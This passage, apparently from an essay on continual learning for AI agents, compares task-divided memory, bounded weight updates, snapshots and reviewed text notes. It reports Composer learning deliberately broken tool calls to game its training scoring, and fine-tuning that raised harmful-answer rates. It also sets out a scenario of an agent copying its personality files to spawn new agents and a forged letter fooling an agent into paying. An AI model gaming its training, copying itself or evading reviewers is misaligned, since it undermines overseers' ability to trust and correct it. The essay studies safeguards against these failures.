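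Read-only access, the last step, prevents an instance from weakening its own rules or passing on a change that an outsider persuaded it to make. But an instance that notices an error in a note can only report it, and every other instance keeps using the note until someone reviews the report.

### Dividing memory by task

Even a correct and well-tested lesson can do harm when applied to a task it doesn't fit. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) showed this with an agent that repairs short programs. The programs came from nine families, each with its own repair rule, such as how to treat the ends of a range. In each of 12 rounds, the agent repaired four programs from one family, and the same model then proposed a revised instruction of up to 360 characters. Software compared the old and new instructions on four more programs. It accepted the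 new one only if it did clearly better on tests the agent hadn't seen and didn't make repairs worse on families from earlier rounds.

An agent with one global memory follows an accepted instruction in every task. An agent with divided memory follows the instruction only in the task family that produced it, and uses its original instruction elsewhere. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, on hidden tests from all nine families. Each stream is one complete sequence of 12 rounds.

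| | Performance, 8 streams | Performance, 27 streams | Lessons accepted, 27 streams | Accepted lessons that lowered performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updating | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0 | 0 |
| One global memory | 0.713 | 0.785 | 12 | 6 |
| Memory divided by family | 0.816 | 0.848 | 63 | 0 |

In the eight-stream experiment, both kinds of memory held the same lessons, so the difference between 0.713 and 0.816 comes entirely from where the agent applied them. Each stream accepted a single rule about the ends of a range. The rule raised performance in its own family by 0.398 but lowered it by 0.461 in the missing-values family and by 0.234 in another. It made the agent worse overall in six of the eight streams, although it had passed the check.

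In the larger experiment, with 27 streams, the lessons could develop differently under each kind of memory. Divided memory gained 0.063 over global memory and 0.055 over never updating, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance. Global memory scored 0.008 lower than never updating. That difference could easily be chance, but updating global memory still brought no measured benefit.

The strict check needed about four times as many model calls as accepting every proposal, and it rejected many useful lessons. With divided memory, a looser check that used only the tests visible to the agent accepted 287 lessons, compared with 63 under the strict check. Eleven of the 287 lowered performance, but average performance rose to 0.884. With global memory, the same looser check reduced performance to 0.744. Dividing the memory limited the damage from bad lessons so much that the strict check lost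 more by rejecting useful lessons than it gained by blocking bad ones. A furniture maker shouldn't use the looser check for payments, where one bad lesson can cost more than many good ones bring in.

Delaying review also reduced performance. When Cheng and colleagues saved all the proposals for a single review in the last round, average performance was 0.798, barely above that of an agent that never updated. Even after that review, the agent did worse on the final tests than one that had added lessons along the way.

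The agent also has to find the right lesson. In the main experiment, the researchers told the software which family each task belonged to. When the software had to work this out itself, average performance fell from 0.848 to 0.810. In a separate test, agents scored 0.862 with the right lesson, 0.764 with their original instruction and 0.686 with a lesson from the wrong family. Matching is easier for a company that already assigns each instance a role, because an instance that handles invoices can receive the notes on invoices.

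The benefit may be smaller with stronger models. In a repeat with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, every method scored between 0.909 and 0.916. That model had little left to learn, and over 40 percent of its responses to requests for a lesson contained no usable lesson. The main experiment also provides little evidence about keeping lessons up to date. A family that already had a lesson came up again 17 times, and the system never accepted a replacement. The correct repairs stayed the same throughout, whereas the furniture maker's suppliers change their terms.

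Other experiments support dividing memory. Zhang and colleagues got better lessons when they summarized each type of task separately, and saw faster decline when they mixed types in one update. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that agents retrieved irrelevant experience as their unsorted memories grew, and that grouping experience by workflow reduced the problem. Anthropic similarly suggests giving each user, team or project its own store.

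Dividing lessons by role keeps them from other roles that could use them. If the haulier moves, the people and agents who order deliveries need the new address as much as those who pay the bills. A sensible compromise is to share facts across the company but confine rules about how to act to the role where they were learned, since the harmful lessons in the repair experiment were all rules.

### Limits on learning in the weights

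Developers can put similar limits on an agent that learns through its weights. A *bounded update* can move the agent only a limited distance from the version that evaluators tested. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, gives a formula that pushes training in this direction. Without an optional term for stored past preferences, training minimizes

loss = *L* + *λR*

*L* measures how badly the model meets people's current preferences, *R* measures how far it has moved from earlier approved versions, and *λ* sets how much that distance counts. A high *λ* keeps the model close to the versions evaluators approved but limits how much it can learn.

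This is a penalty rather than a firm limit, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. The reference version also matters. If each update can move the model by 1 percent from the previous version, fifty updates could move it by as much as 50 percent, whereas a limit measured from the tested version would keep the total change to 1 percent.

Developers can also retrain a model's character at regular intervals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a test in which several models trained on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Afterwards, direct attempts to get harmful answers succeeded between 20 and 60 percent of the time, depending on the model, up from about 2 percent. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 safety samples from the models' earlier training, the rate stayed at about 2 percent, and the models' scores on tests of their values largely recovered.

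This is more encouraging than Shao and colleagues' experiment, where safety training restored little of what self-training had damaged. One difference is that they added the safety training afterwards instead of mixing it in. But chemistry lessons don't reward bad conduct, and safety samples might work less well when an agent's job keeps rewarding it for, say, delaying payments.

The third limit is to separate learning from use. The developer trains a copy, tests it and releases it as a fixed *snapshot*. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes it, the model doesn't learn and serve users at the same time. A snapshot is therefore like an approved, read-only note. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the usual interval between such updates at weeks to months.

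Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer is far faster, but Composer has learned some unwanted habits from it. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training software discarded those examples instead of penalizing them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed the second habit through monitoring and changed the scoring in both cases. A quick test of coding skill could easily miss such habits.

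*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers may keep their freely learning agents in-house and release snapshots only as often as they can test them thoroughly. But if such agents turn out to be much more capable, and open versions become available, competition could push developers to release the agents themselves.

### Why text is easier to check and to copy

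A reviewer can read a note but not a weight update. According to the post on continual learning, a text filter can examine what the agent retained instead of everything it was shown. For the haulier, this means checking one line instead of a year of invoices and emails.

The same compactness makes text easy to copy. A frontier model's weights are very large and closely guarded by its developer, but an agent's notes may fit in an email. The post describes a scenario, credited to the writer Egg Syntax, where an agent copies the files that define its personality and starts new agents from them, without needing to steal any weights. A thief at the furniture maker would more likely want the file of supplier discounts. Read-only access doesn't prevent either kind of copying, because an instance can send out anything it can read.

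The post nevertheless describes unreadable memory shared between agents as the greater danger. That seems right, because a company can search for copies of a text and read them.

HunterJay suggests training models to write better notes by scoring how well later instances perform with them and penalizing length, but warns that this could produce dense notes that people struggle to read. A reviewer should reject a note they can't understand, even if it improves results.

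### Where the pipeline can fail

Some useful knowledge may be hard to write down. The heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, for example, could hardly have put their familiarity with their teams into a memo. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) provides some similar evidence for models. In its experiments, small models updated their weights after each exchange with a user. After 50 exchanges, the updated model's answers beat the original's in over 85 percent of comparisons. The study suggests that this kind of learning can pick up preferences that are difficult to express in a prompt. Yet the preferences tested included concise and casual answers, which anyone could request in one line.

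Reviewers will also approve some bad lessons. Someone thinking only of insurance forms would probably have approved the *SEABench* agent's rule about including full membership numbers. The choice of tests matters as well. Of the 479 proposed changes that Cheng and colleagues examined, 197 were harmful but counted as improvements on the tests the agent could see. Only three harmful changes counted as improvements under a score based on tests it couldn't see.

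A second reviewer helps only if it catches bad lessons that the first one misses. Suppose the clerk and a checking model each pass one bad lesson in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one bad lesson in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same lessons, one in ten still does. Two copies of the same model make a poor pair of reviewers because they are likely to miss the same lessons.

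A shared store can also spread one agent's mistake to all the others. Suppose a company has ten offices, each with its own agent and unreviewed notes, and a forged letter fools one agent into paying the forger. If all ten offices read one approved store and the reviewer passes the letter, all ten pay. If each office would lose the same amount, the shared store does less harm on average only if the reviewer stops more than nine in ten bad lessons. With *n* offices, the reviewer must stop a share greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

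Once somebody finds the error, one correction to the shared store fixes it in every office. The company could also release each approved note to one office first and to the others a week later. That would limit the damage from mistakes that show up quickly, but it would delay good lessons by another week.

### Whether notes are enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes, detailed documentation and a long context window can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. In an example with invented numbers, a model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, it fills the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and condenses them. The post describes this as close to a worst case, because most notes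 can just point to longer documents. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

The post on continual learning also finds it plausible that readable notes will be enough to automate most office jobs, but expects that the hardest work, such as mathematics or cancer research, could still require changes to the weights. It quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models can invent new fields, and then further fields that build on them, without human help. If they can, he argues, they will have to update their weights, because no context window could hold centuries of unfamiliar and interrelated ideas. His argument is about whole new bodies of knowledge, so it doesn't settle how far notes could take a model on a single research problem.

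Companies have taken both sides. Letta, which sells agents with lasting memory, calls learning in text the key to agents that improve over time. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far too complex for any fixed model, and Sutton calls networks' tendency to forget old skills "totally curable."

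The few direct comparisons have conflicting results. *CLaaS* (2026) reports that on one adversarial task, weight updates carried over better to later work and caused less forgetting than learning in the context window. Results on the benchmark by Fan and colleagues favored learning in the context window.

Deployers may not have to choose between agents that accumulate knowledge and instances they can discard. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes agents that read notes written by a separate agent and never write any themselves. Engram, which has a commercial interest in the result, trained the reading agents' weights to use a fixed set of notes. The agents worked on legal research at an invented law firm, data analysis for an invented office-supplies business, and questions about Engram's own documents. On new tasks, the trained models were 7 to 20 percentage points more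 accurate than the same models without training, given the same notes. A trained model still did better than an untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, which suggests that it had learned to use notes in general rather than just memorizing these.

This arrangement fits the four-step pipeline well. The facts stay in text that the clerk can check, and the developer can test the trained model once and release it as a snapshot. When the haulier's surcharge ends, the clerk changes a line in the notes, and the model doesn't need retraining.
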